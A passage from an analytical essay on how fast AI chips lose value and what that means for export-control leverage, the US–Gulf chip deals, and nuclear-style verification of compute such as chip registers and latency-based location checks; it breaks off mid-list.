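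Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured how quickly this pressure builds. They found that the top speed of Nvidia's data-center chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while power consumption doubled only about every 15 years. The number of operations per unit of energy therefore doubled about every

1 ÷ (1/1.43 − 1/15) ≈ 1.6 years,

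and a five-year-old chip needs roughly nine times as much electricity per operation as a new one. Launch prices doubled about every five years, which means that operations per dollar doubled every two years or so, somewhat more slowly than operations per unit of energy. Memory speed lagged behind both, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Since generating text depends heavily on memory speed, an old chip falls behind more slowly at that job than its arithmetic speed suggests.

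Cao and colleagues used the second-hand cluster to run a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so no single chip could hold the model. Their software cut the model into as many as 80 slices, and each V100 computed one slice and passed the result to the next. The servers' ordinary processors moved the data in the background so that the V100s didn't have to wait for it.

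The table shows the cost per million tokens for requests with long questions and short answers, if the hardware runs continuously for three years. The researchers used Chinese and American industrial electricity prices.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Electricity only, China | Hardware and electricity, China | Hardware and electricity, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 new B200s | 37,045 | $0.0017 | $0.17 | $0.18 |
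| 8 used H100s | 19,885 | $0.0022 | $0.08 | $0.09 |
| 8 used A100s | 8,642 | $0.0041 | $0.06 | $0.07 |
| 128 used V100s | 1,512 | $0.07 | $0.12 | $0.26 |

The V100s use about 41 times as much electricity per token as the B200s. They still cost less overall than new B200s at China's low power prices, but more at American prices. This comparison favors the V100s because it counts only the $7,680 cost of their chips, while the B200 price covers a whole machine. At about $22,000 for the complete cluster, the V100s come to about $0.22 in China and cost more than the B200s there too. But for requests with short questions and long answers, the V100s remain cheaper in both countries even at the higher price. The A100, which was nearly six years old, is the best value in the table.

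The 128 V100s have a combined TPP of 256,000, close to the 288,000 of the eight B200s, but the B200s produce 24 times as many tokens in the table. A regulator who counts old chips by their top speed will overestimate what they can do.

Cao and colleagues expect the market for old chips to be in inference, and don't recommend them for training. The links between V100s run at a third of the speed of those between H100s, and one failed chip can force a long training run to restart from its last saved copy.

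Whether an owner retires a chip early also depends on what the owner is short of. If a data center can't get more power from the grid, every V100 in it uses electricity that a B200 could turn into about 40 times as many tokens, so the owner should replace it even if the V100 is still profitable. If the owner has power but can't buy B200s, the owner keeps the V100. Export controls put Chinese companies in the second position, so they probably keep old chips in use longer than American companies do.

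### Rents in 2026

A shortage of newer chips pushed up the rent of H100s in 2026. Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, put the rent at $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The article attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or the newer Rubin chips and rented H100s instead. It also reports that the rent had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within thirty days.

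The size of the rise since January is harder to establish, because two articles give different figures from the same Ornn data, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz charted in October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since the start of the year and H200 rents 160 percent. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 percent and 143 percent, and 9 percent for the A100. The articles may be using different baselines, since Asianet Newsable describes a range of 9 to 143 percent as the gap between actual rents and a steady six-year decline. Both report an overall rise, but the Russian article adds that rents first fell, with the H100 about 23 percent below its January level at one point in the first quarter, before demand recovered in the spring.

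Advertised rents overstate what customers pay. In mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $3 per chip-hour assumed in earlier calculations lies between the two. The market has had rather poor price information. S&P Global, which has published commodity prices for over a century, started daily assessments of chip rents only in late 2026, as S&P Global Energy announced.

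Prices for longer contracts rose as well. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in the price of renting an H100 for a year and attributed it to a surge in demand from AI developers and their customers. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia benefits when buyers believe that its chips hold their value, and Kress gave only the maximum increase, so the typical one may have been lower.

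The shortage didn't raise rents for every old chip. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks advertised rents at 75 providers, the median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. The median for the group that includes the A100, H100 and H200 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The listings behind each median change from month to month, so small movements mean little, but the fall for the oldest chips was large.

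In late November, H100 and H200 rents were still rising, but the rent of the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A day earlier, Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) had reported that SpaceX was cutting its rates for Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent. If new chips become cheaper and easier to get, renters will have no reason to pay high prices for old ones.

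During the shortage, customers paid for computing almost regardless of the chip's age. In Ornn's September figures, the H100 rented for 49 percent of the B200's price, and its top speed is 44 percent of the B200's, so renters paid about 10 percent more per operation on the older chip. The H100 was also far from being too expensive to run. Its 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling, cost about 17 cents an hour at the American industrial price, a sixteenth of its $2.74 hourly rent.

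Export controls make the shortage worse in China. A B300 rack that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* recorded an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for a complete server with older H100 chips. At 85,000 yuan a month, the highest rent for such a server in the Yangtze River Delta, a buyer would need 40 months to recover that price, before paying for electricity. SMM warns that a single quote doesn't represent the market, and possibly nobody paid this price. But the seller presumably hoped to find a buyer who expected the server to stay useful for more than three years.

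### The dispute over useful lives

A company that buys a $30,000 server spreads the expense over the server's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it, usually in equal yearly amounts. The yearly expense is $7,500 with a four-year life and $5,000 with a six-year life. The company has spent the same cash either way, but with the longer life it reports a higher profit in each of the first four years.

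Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together held $1.46 trillion of buildings, equipment and other physical assets by mid-2026 (Singh, *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists the amortization of data centers as a cloud company's most critical cost.

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that large cloud companies used to assume that servers would last three or four years and now mostly assume five or six. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called extending the assumed lifespans in this way "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued partly that Nvidia releases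 new chips every two or three years, so it makes little sense to assume that old ones last longer than before.

In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta instead lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years. The change reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to annual report figures cited in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). These useful-life estimates cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they don't directly show how long an H100 lasts.

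Cooper doesn't think the estimates are unreasonable. Under the accounting rules, useful life is the time a company expects to use the equipment, so two companies can honestly give the same server different lives. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale value before it spreads the cost, which narrows the difference in the yearly charge. A company that picks too long a life has to book a loss when it retires the equipment early, as Amazon did.

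He is more worried about the accounting rules themselves. When a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, it leaves past years unchanged and spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life. After two years at $7,500 a year, the $30,000 server still has $15,000 on the books. If the company then decides that the server will last six years in total, it charges $3,750 in each of the four remaining years. That is half the old charge, and less than the $5,000 a year it would have charged by assuming six years from the start. American rules, unlike international ones, also don't require a company to depreciate an asset's major components separately. If long-lived parts share one useful life with chips that wear out or go out of date sooner, the charge in the early years may be too low.

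Buildings are depreciated on a separate schedule from chips. In October 2026 Microsoft lengthened the stated life of its offices and data centers from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. That change affects the company's profits but isn't evidence of how fast chips lose value.

Company heads now cite the strong market in their defence. Feeley reports that in October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said "even an H100" was worth more than a year earlier because computing power was scarce. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replies that an old chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment doesn't pay off. He distinguishes between what a buyer would pay for a chip, what it earns inside the company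 and what the same computing capacity would cost to buy today. Meta doesn't rent its chips to outsiders, so he uses market prices only as a cross-check in its case.

The resale figures are weak support for Burry, but they don't settle the dispute. V100s sold for about 2 percent of their launch price after six years, close to the zero value that a six-year schedule assigns at that age. The disagreement is mostly about the earlier years, for which Cao and colleagues have few prices or none. They also estimate that chips typically leave a large data center about three years after delivery, which is about the length of the warranty. That supports Burry if the owners dispose of the chips then. Rents in 2026 are evidence against him, but the H100 was only about four years old then. Nobody will know until 2028 or so whether chips of that generation still earn enough to be worth running at the age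 companies have assumed, and a glut before then would change the answer.

### Nuclear lifetimes

Nuclear plants last much longer than chips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time, and several reactors now have permission to run for 80. Like the useful lives in company accounts, the 40-year term is partly a convention. The Commission says it was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not on a technical limit.

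Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock loses only about 0.3 percent in a century. Its own radiation also slowly damages the metal, but in 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that most types of plutonium core in American warheads would last at least 100 years. Plutonium also doesn't become obsolete. A kilogram separated in 1965 works as well as one separated last year, and nobody is developing a better isotope to replace it.

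Some nuclear weapon components do need regular replacement. Many modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of the explosion. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so a stock loses 5.5 percent a year, or about a quarter in five years, and technicians have to replenish it periodically. The United States shut down its last reactor dedicated to making tritium in 1988 and for years relied on what it recovered from dismantled warheads. In 2003 it began producing tritium again, in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee. A country with such warheads therefore needs a continuing supply of tritium, just as a company that wants to keep up in AI needs new chips, and in both cases this need affects how much a supplier can demand.

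Enrichment equipment is the closest nuclear parallel, and some of it was retired for using too much electricity while it still worked. Before centrifuges took over, the United States and France enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit, while a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50. That 50-fold difference is close to the 41-fold difference between V100s and B200s. The last American diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, opened in 1952 and stopped enriching uranium in 2013, largely because it could no longer compete on cost. It ran for about ten times as long as cloud companies now expect to use their servers.

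## What short chip life does to supply deals

Most power reactors shut down every one to two years to replace roughly a third of their fuel. If the supplier refuses the next load, the operator can run on the old fuel for a while at falling power before the reactor stops producing electricity. An AI chip needs no fuel from its maker. A data center that can never buy another Nvidia chip will do almost as much work next year as it does now, and its owner falls behind mainly because others keep buying new chips.

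In some ways a buyer of nuclear fuel is better protected than a buyer of chips. Uranium doesn't go out of date, and fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a power company can store several years' supply. Stored chips become outdated as fast as chips in use, and they earn nothing. A fuel buyer may also find another seller. The United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur reactors after Congress tightened the export law in 1978, and France took over in 1982. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals.

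### A fleet that stops growing

Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the leading AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Suppose a buyer owns as much computing power as the largest cluster on the day deliveries stop. After t years its share of the frontier is

1 ÷ 2.5^t,

or 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. The table adds two variations. In one, a tenth of the chips also fail for good each year, which is the pessimistic reading of Meta's fault record. In the other, the leading clusters grow only 1.5-fold a year.

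| Years without new chips | 2.5-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth, a tenth of chips lost each year | 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 30% |

Nearly all of the decline comes from growth elsewhere. If shortages of power or money slowed that growth, a cut-off would hurt much less, so a supplier that relies on the threat of a cut-off is assuming that the growth will continue. The percentages matter only to a buyer who wants to compete at the frontier, and a ministry that uses its chips to translate documents can ignore them for years.

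After the sale, the maker mainly supplies repairs and software. If it withdraws repairs, the owner loses at most the difference between the second and third columns, and can reduce that loss by using parts from dead servers or buying second-hand parts. If it withdraws software support, existing software keeps working, but new kinds of model may need newer versions, and nobody will fix security holes in the old ones. ASML's lithography machines, by contrast, need regular attention from the company's engineers, so a ban on servicing them affects their owners much sooner.

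### The next shipment as leverage

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argue in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that the strongest tool for enforcing a chip deal is the threat to refuse future export licences. Their reason is that chips have to be replaced every three to five years. Cloud companies now assume longer lives in their accounts, but the argument still holds because an owner without new chips falls behind long before the old ones fail. Refusing licences also doesn't require the supplier to get anything back, which is the difficulty with the nuclear right of return.

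The United States was using this kind of pressure in late 2026. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped the shipments in November, as Washington tried to stop Chinese access to AI technology in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A halt doesn't affect the chips already there, and it cuts off honest operators as well as dishonest ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of its remote-access rule. A downgrade would mostly affect what those countries can buy later.

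The threat works only if the supplier notices a breach while the buyer still wants something. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would refuse any deal unless the receiving country reliably provides the information needed to detect violations. The supplier also needs to stay ahead. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in May 2025 that American leverage was probably the greatest it would be for years. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) warns that Chinese progress in chips and cloud services may be shortening the time left to set terms.

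Chips that a country obtained illegally lose value in the same way, whereas stolen plutonium keeps its value. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips in China made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year and all smuggling stopped, those chips would make up about 0.5 percent two years later. China would need a steady supply of smuggled chips to keep the benefit, so enforcement is useful even if it begins late.

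### Using chips while they are new

Rapid decline also gives the owner a reason to hurry. If a chip's value relative to the frontier falls 2.5-fold a year, the share of its lifetime value that the owner gets in the first T years is

1 − 2.5^−T,

which comes to 37 percent in the first six months and 60 percent in the first year. A buyer who means to break the terms does best to break them early. An inspector who takes a year to prove a breach, and an official who then refuses the next licence, act after the chips have delivered more than half of their competitive value.

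The products can outlast the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 2.5 H100s. Counting the slightly newer GB300 the same way, 35,000 of them equal about 87,500 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (87,500 × 3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 33 days.

No later decision about licences undoes that run, and the owner keeps the weights.

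### Tasks that stay the same size

Old chips can still concern a supplier because some dangerous uses need only a fixed level of capability, and better algorithms reduce the computing required to reach it. Old chips generally matter less in a contest over who has the best AI. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. The model that took those 35,000 chips 33 days to produce would take them 17 days a year later and about 4 days after three years. By then the fleet's computing power relative to the frontier has fallen to 6 percent of what it was, but the chips can produce that model eight times as fast.

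Some government uses don't depend on AI progress. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that runs advanced nuclear weapons simulations, uses 44,000 AMD chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think tens of thousands of exported chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis, and that chip controls can't practically prevent this because so many people can already rent clusters of that size. The comparison with El Capitan somewhat overstates what AI chips can do, since such simulations rely on 64-bit arithmetic, at which AI chips are much slower.

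As a fleet of chips ages, it adds less to the danger, and taking it out of use achieves less, because the same capability becomes cheap enough for many others to reach. But the capability is just as harmful when many others have it. A supplier that wants to preserve a lead can rely on withholding new chips, while one that wants to prevent a particular misuse has to keep checking how customers use their old ones.

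### The Gulf deals, from announcement to delivery

American chip deals with the Gulf states are a test of these ideas because the buyers have money and energy but can't make advanced chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement to import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Chavez reports that about 100,000 a year would go to G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and 400,000 to American companies running data centers there. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, planned a first purchase of 18,000.

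The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 Washington authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). A one-gigawatt data center holds roughly 500,000 chips, according to a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, so each approval covered about 7 percent of one.

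Delivery took even longer. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington said "the first batch" had arrived and more was on the way, but gave no number, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips* reported that he also expected the first 200 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi to start up "very soon". Humain received at least some chips in December 2025. In October 2026 it announced about 27,000 more with Nvidia, in phases starting that quarter, with large-scale installation from mid-2027.

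Every stage gives the supplier another chance to stop if the buyer breaks the terms, but the added delay also hurts buyers who comply. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a chip that arrives six months late has lost 37 percent of its value relative to the frontier. The Middle East Institute memo objects that chips have a short peak before the next generation and that regulatory delay erodes the return on them. It asks for a published timeline from approval to delivery.

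Negotiation can use up more of a chip's life than shipping does. The Emirati framework dates from May 2025, and the rule that put it into American regulations appeared 14 months later, long enough for the leading clusters to grow 2.9-fold at the assumed rate. Nuclear negotiations often take longer, but without such rapid obsolescence. The United States and India announced their civil nuclear deal in July 2005 and brought the agreement into force 41 months later, in December 2008. A chip fleet frozen for that long would have fallen to about 4 percent of the frontier. Negotiators of a chip agreement therefore have to write limits that officials can update without reopening it, or accept that the limits will mean something different by the time they apply.

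### Terms in late 2026

The three Gulf states with large chip deals held different kinds of permission by the end of November 2026.

| Country | Quantity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 in 2025; no numerical limit for approved recipients since July 2026 | No licence needed for the government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies |
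| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for Humain | A licence that Washington can revoke |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips through 2028, of which 100,000 for the state company QAI and 200,000 for American operators | Conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks |

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the country into an export category alongside close American allies. Emirati companies other than G42 and Core42 still need a licence for chips. The permission for those two expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise. If they haven't become "U.S. companies" by then, a term the rule doesn't define, they must apply to keep it. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says the term could mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing shareholders.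 She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

A nine-month permission is short by the standards of nuclear trade, but it suits an asset that loses value this fast. A chip that G42 received in July 2026 will have about half its initial value relative to the frontier when the permission lapses, so the company will want new ones. But because the July rule sets no numerical limit, G42 also has a reason to import as many chips as it can before April.

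The Saudi and Emirati approvals of 2025 count GB300-equivalents, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) instead counts "advanced chips". If the speed of Nvidia's chips keeps doubling every 1.43 years, 100,000 chips bought in late 2028 will have about 2.6 times the computing power of 100,000 bought in late 2026. Unless the unpublished terms include a conversion, Qatar can get more computing power from the same number of chips by buying them later.

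### Seizure and pooling

A host government could seize the data centers on its territory, or order its companies to pool their chips for one large model. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite pooling as the reason to limit a country's total number of chips as well as each company's share. They think nationalizing and combining existing data centers would be difficult, and splitting the chips among several owners reduces the risk.

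The preliminary Emirati numbers show what a seizure might yield. One year's full quota would put 100,000 chips with G42 and 400,000 with American companies. A government that took everything would have five times as many chips as its own company held. Washington would presumably stop all deliveries, and the frontier would overtake the gain in

ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years.

After about 21 months, the whole pool would be back to the level of G42's own chips on the day of the seizure. In Qatar, where seizing the American sites would triple the state company's holding, this would take about 14 months.

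That would seriously harm a state that wants a lasting AI industry, so seizure is unattractive in ordinary times. It would do much less to deter a government that wants one big result. The 500,000 chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks if the seizing state could link them and had people able to run them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that many of the countries buying chips are short of such people. The seized machines might also hold the weights of American models, which, if unencrypted, would be valuable even without the chips.

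Contracts offer limited help here. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 includes financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts, according to Chavez. These terms are useful against a commercial partner that breaks its promises, but they wouldn't stop a government that had decided to seize the building. As of October 2025, nobody had announced an equivalent agreement for the Abu Dhabi campus or for Humain.

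So far the Gulf's data centers have suffered more from attack than from seizure. Strikes in March 2026, during the war with Iran, hit two Amazon facilities in the Emirates. EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Destroying the buyer's chips ends the supplier's leverage only if the buyer gives up, because a buyer that wants to rebuild needs the supplier more than before.

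### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the deals as a way to tie the region to American technology before China can. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, argues in its memo that the modest approvals of 2025 created a legal mechanism for much larger ones and kept Gulf growth "anchored" to American systems. In October 2026 he told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies) and that he could hardly imagine a full reversal. Regulators base their case partly on supervision by their export control officer in the Emirates, who works with local authorities to prevent diversion.

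Lock-in also affects the supplier, though. If Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI depend on sites in Abu Dhabi, they will lobby against an American decision to cut off the Emirates, because it would harm them too. Emirati funds have also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. As the partnership grows, the threat to withhold the next shipment becomes less believable, even though the buyer needs new chips as much as before.

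Critics think Washington gave up its leverage for too little in return. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July rule lets G42 buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, while the Emirates made no visible concessions on China or Russia. It adds that restrictions on Chinese remote access came through licences that no longer apply. It also notes that the Emirati national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture belonging to the Trump and Witkoff families. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that purchase affected the approvals.

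The complaint about security conditions is serious, but the article doesn't mention that G42's permission expires in April 2027. The concern about remote access has since been partly addressed. Holland & Knight explains that the July rule left restrictions on particular end uses in force, including the November limit on renting to Chinese companies. That limit therefore appears to bind G42 too. The objection that Washington asked for little in return is harder to answer. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* had suggested making continued chip access depend on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. It noted that when G42 sold its Chinese holdings in 2024, control of them passed to another fund under the same national security adviser. The July rule contains no such condition, but Washington can still ask for one before it renews G42's permission.

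## Nuclear methods that could be adapted to chips

Some researchers accept that compute has no critical mass, that customers can use it from abroad and that its products are files, but still think some nuclear inspection methods are worth borrowing. Baker makes the most thorough case. Working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, he studied how states checked compliance with non-proliferation treaties, US agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia to limit missiles and bombers, and bans on nuclear tests. He then asked which problems of an AI treaty would be new.

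### What inspectors checked and what they missed

Under the non-proliferation treaties, inspectors visit declared sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive materials, they test enough random samples to have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. The first missile treaties relied on satellites because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. Starting with a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other the location of every missile covered and sent inspectors to count and measure them. For the test bans, about 300 stations monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles, and they detected all six of North Korea's tests.

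As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a declared site under full safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria cheated by building secret facilities instead, and some of Iraq's stood next to buildings that inspectors visited. The negotiators left this gap in the safeguards because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most countries couldn't build a complete fuel cycle, and doubted that any state would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

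After Iraq, the IAEA wrote an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country that accepts it, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Baker reports no known major failure of this stronger system, but it has had very few tests. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while under the protocol. Inspectors found signs of undeclared work there but couldn't establish the details. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with protocols had undeclared material or activities.

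### Why Baker thinks AI could be manageable

Baker calls a problem manageable if states adopted a nuclear system despite a problem at least as hard, and the system worked. He expects three main objections to inspecting chips.

The first objection is secrecy, since a data center holds private data and valuable software. But under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors stand beside open missiles. Soft covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without learning their design. The second objection is cost, which Baker estimates would be about the same as for nuclear verification or lower. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, enough to buy roughly 4,700 new H100s at the 2024 price of $32,000. The last objection is that no law or custom allows such inspections. Nuclear inspection also began without either. It covered only research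 reactors at first, then all declared facilities, and secret ones only from the 1990s.

He concludes that AI's foreseeable problems could be reduced to a scale that states have handled before, if governments prepare. They need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. They also need to start an incomplete inspection system early, with powers they can extend once the political will exists.

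The argument depends heavily on the first condition. Nuclear inspectors never had to find out what a machine had computed, and Baker acknowledges that arms control offers no obvious model for this. Enrichment also scatters uranium particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, whereas a forbidden training run leaves none. The nuclear record shows that suspicious governments will accept intrusive inspection, but it offers much less evidence on whether engineers can build the instruments.

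### How ready the substitutes are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of the published literature, so secret work could be further along. The table pairs some of the mechanisms with the nuclear practices they most resemble.

| Nuclear practice | Counterpart for chips | Readiness |
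|---|---|---|
| Comparing countries' trade records | Analysis of customs data on chips | Usable now |
| Visits to declared sites | Visits to data centers | Usable now |
| Ledger of nuclear material | Register of chips | Needs engineering |
| Cameras that show material hasn't moved | Location checks by software | Needs engineering |
| Measuring what a plant produced | Proof of what a chip computed | Needs research |
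| Seals | Meters and off-switches inside chips | Needs research |
| Two people needed to launch a weapon | Several governments approving each large training run | An idea only |

Inspectors can already find and count AI chips, but the tools a treaty would need most, those for checking how the chips are used, are the least developed.

### A register instead of a ledger

A chip register would give each AI chip an identifier at the factory and record whenever it is sold, moved or scrapped. This is practical partly because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen made chips at or near the leading edge.

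An inspector also has to tell a registered chip from a substitute, a problem that the Supermicro allegations illustrate. A number printed on a casing is easy to copy, but H100s carry secret keys that Nvidia fuses into them at manufacture. The inspector could send the chip a random number, and only the registered chip could return it with the correct signature.

As with nuclear material, inspectors needn't check everything. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability

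1 − (1 − f)^n.

Inspectors need to test about 230 chips to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing from a site with 100,000. If only 100 are missing, they need to test about 2,300.

Chips already sold are the harder problem. Their owners would have to declare them, and some would lie. Baker thinks declarations are useful even then, because a detailed lie gives investigators more claims to disprove. Syria, for example, told inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite for radiation shielding in hospitals, but the purpose listed on the shipping papers was filtering acid. Similarly, if a cloud company declared 50,000 chips in a Malaysian building, inspectors could compare that number with the building's electricity bill.

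Barnett adds that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open military data centers. Most chips may be easy to find, but the rest can be enough to make a treaty fail. Under the earlier assumptions, 29,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is less than 5 percent of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

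He proposes that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, so that chips stay in a few large places that inspectors can find. The Remote Access Rule works against this for Chinese customers, though its monthly supplier reports provide part of a register.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check turns the delay in a chip's reply into a distance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so

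distance ≤ 300 km × (delay in milliseconds ÷ 2).

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Someone cheating can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. Real networks also add delays, so the method gives only an approximate area. It can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but might not distinguish a site in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border.

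Researchers cited in the taxonomy estimate that the system would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has the secure hardware the system would need. Making the system resistant to tampering by a chip's owner needs more research, because someone who extracted the chip's key could leave a small device in Singapore to respond in the chip's place.

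The Chip Security Act would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to a 2026 law-firm advisory on Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill with overwhelming support, and senators added a companion version to the annual defence bill. Neither step makes it law. Regulators would have to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't report its location, because they couldn't tell whether it had been smuggled or just disconnected from the internet. Barnett wants chips to stop working unless their location is verified. A milder rule could count unresponsive chips against the buyer's next order, which would work because buyers need new chips often.

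### Checking what a chip computed

Physical inspection of data centers is technically feasible but reveals little about what the chips are doing. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and memory activity. In one test with cooperating operators, it was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work.

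A more ambitious proposal, from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, would have developers prove what they trained:

1. Software built into each chip periodically saves a copy of the weights it is working on and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any weight changes.
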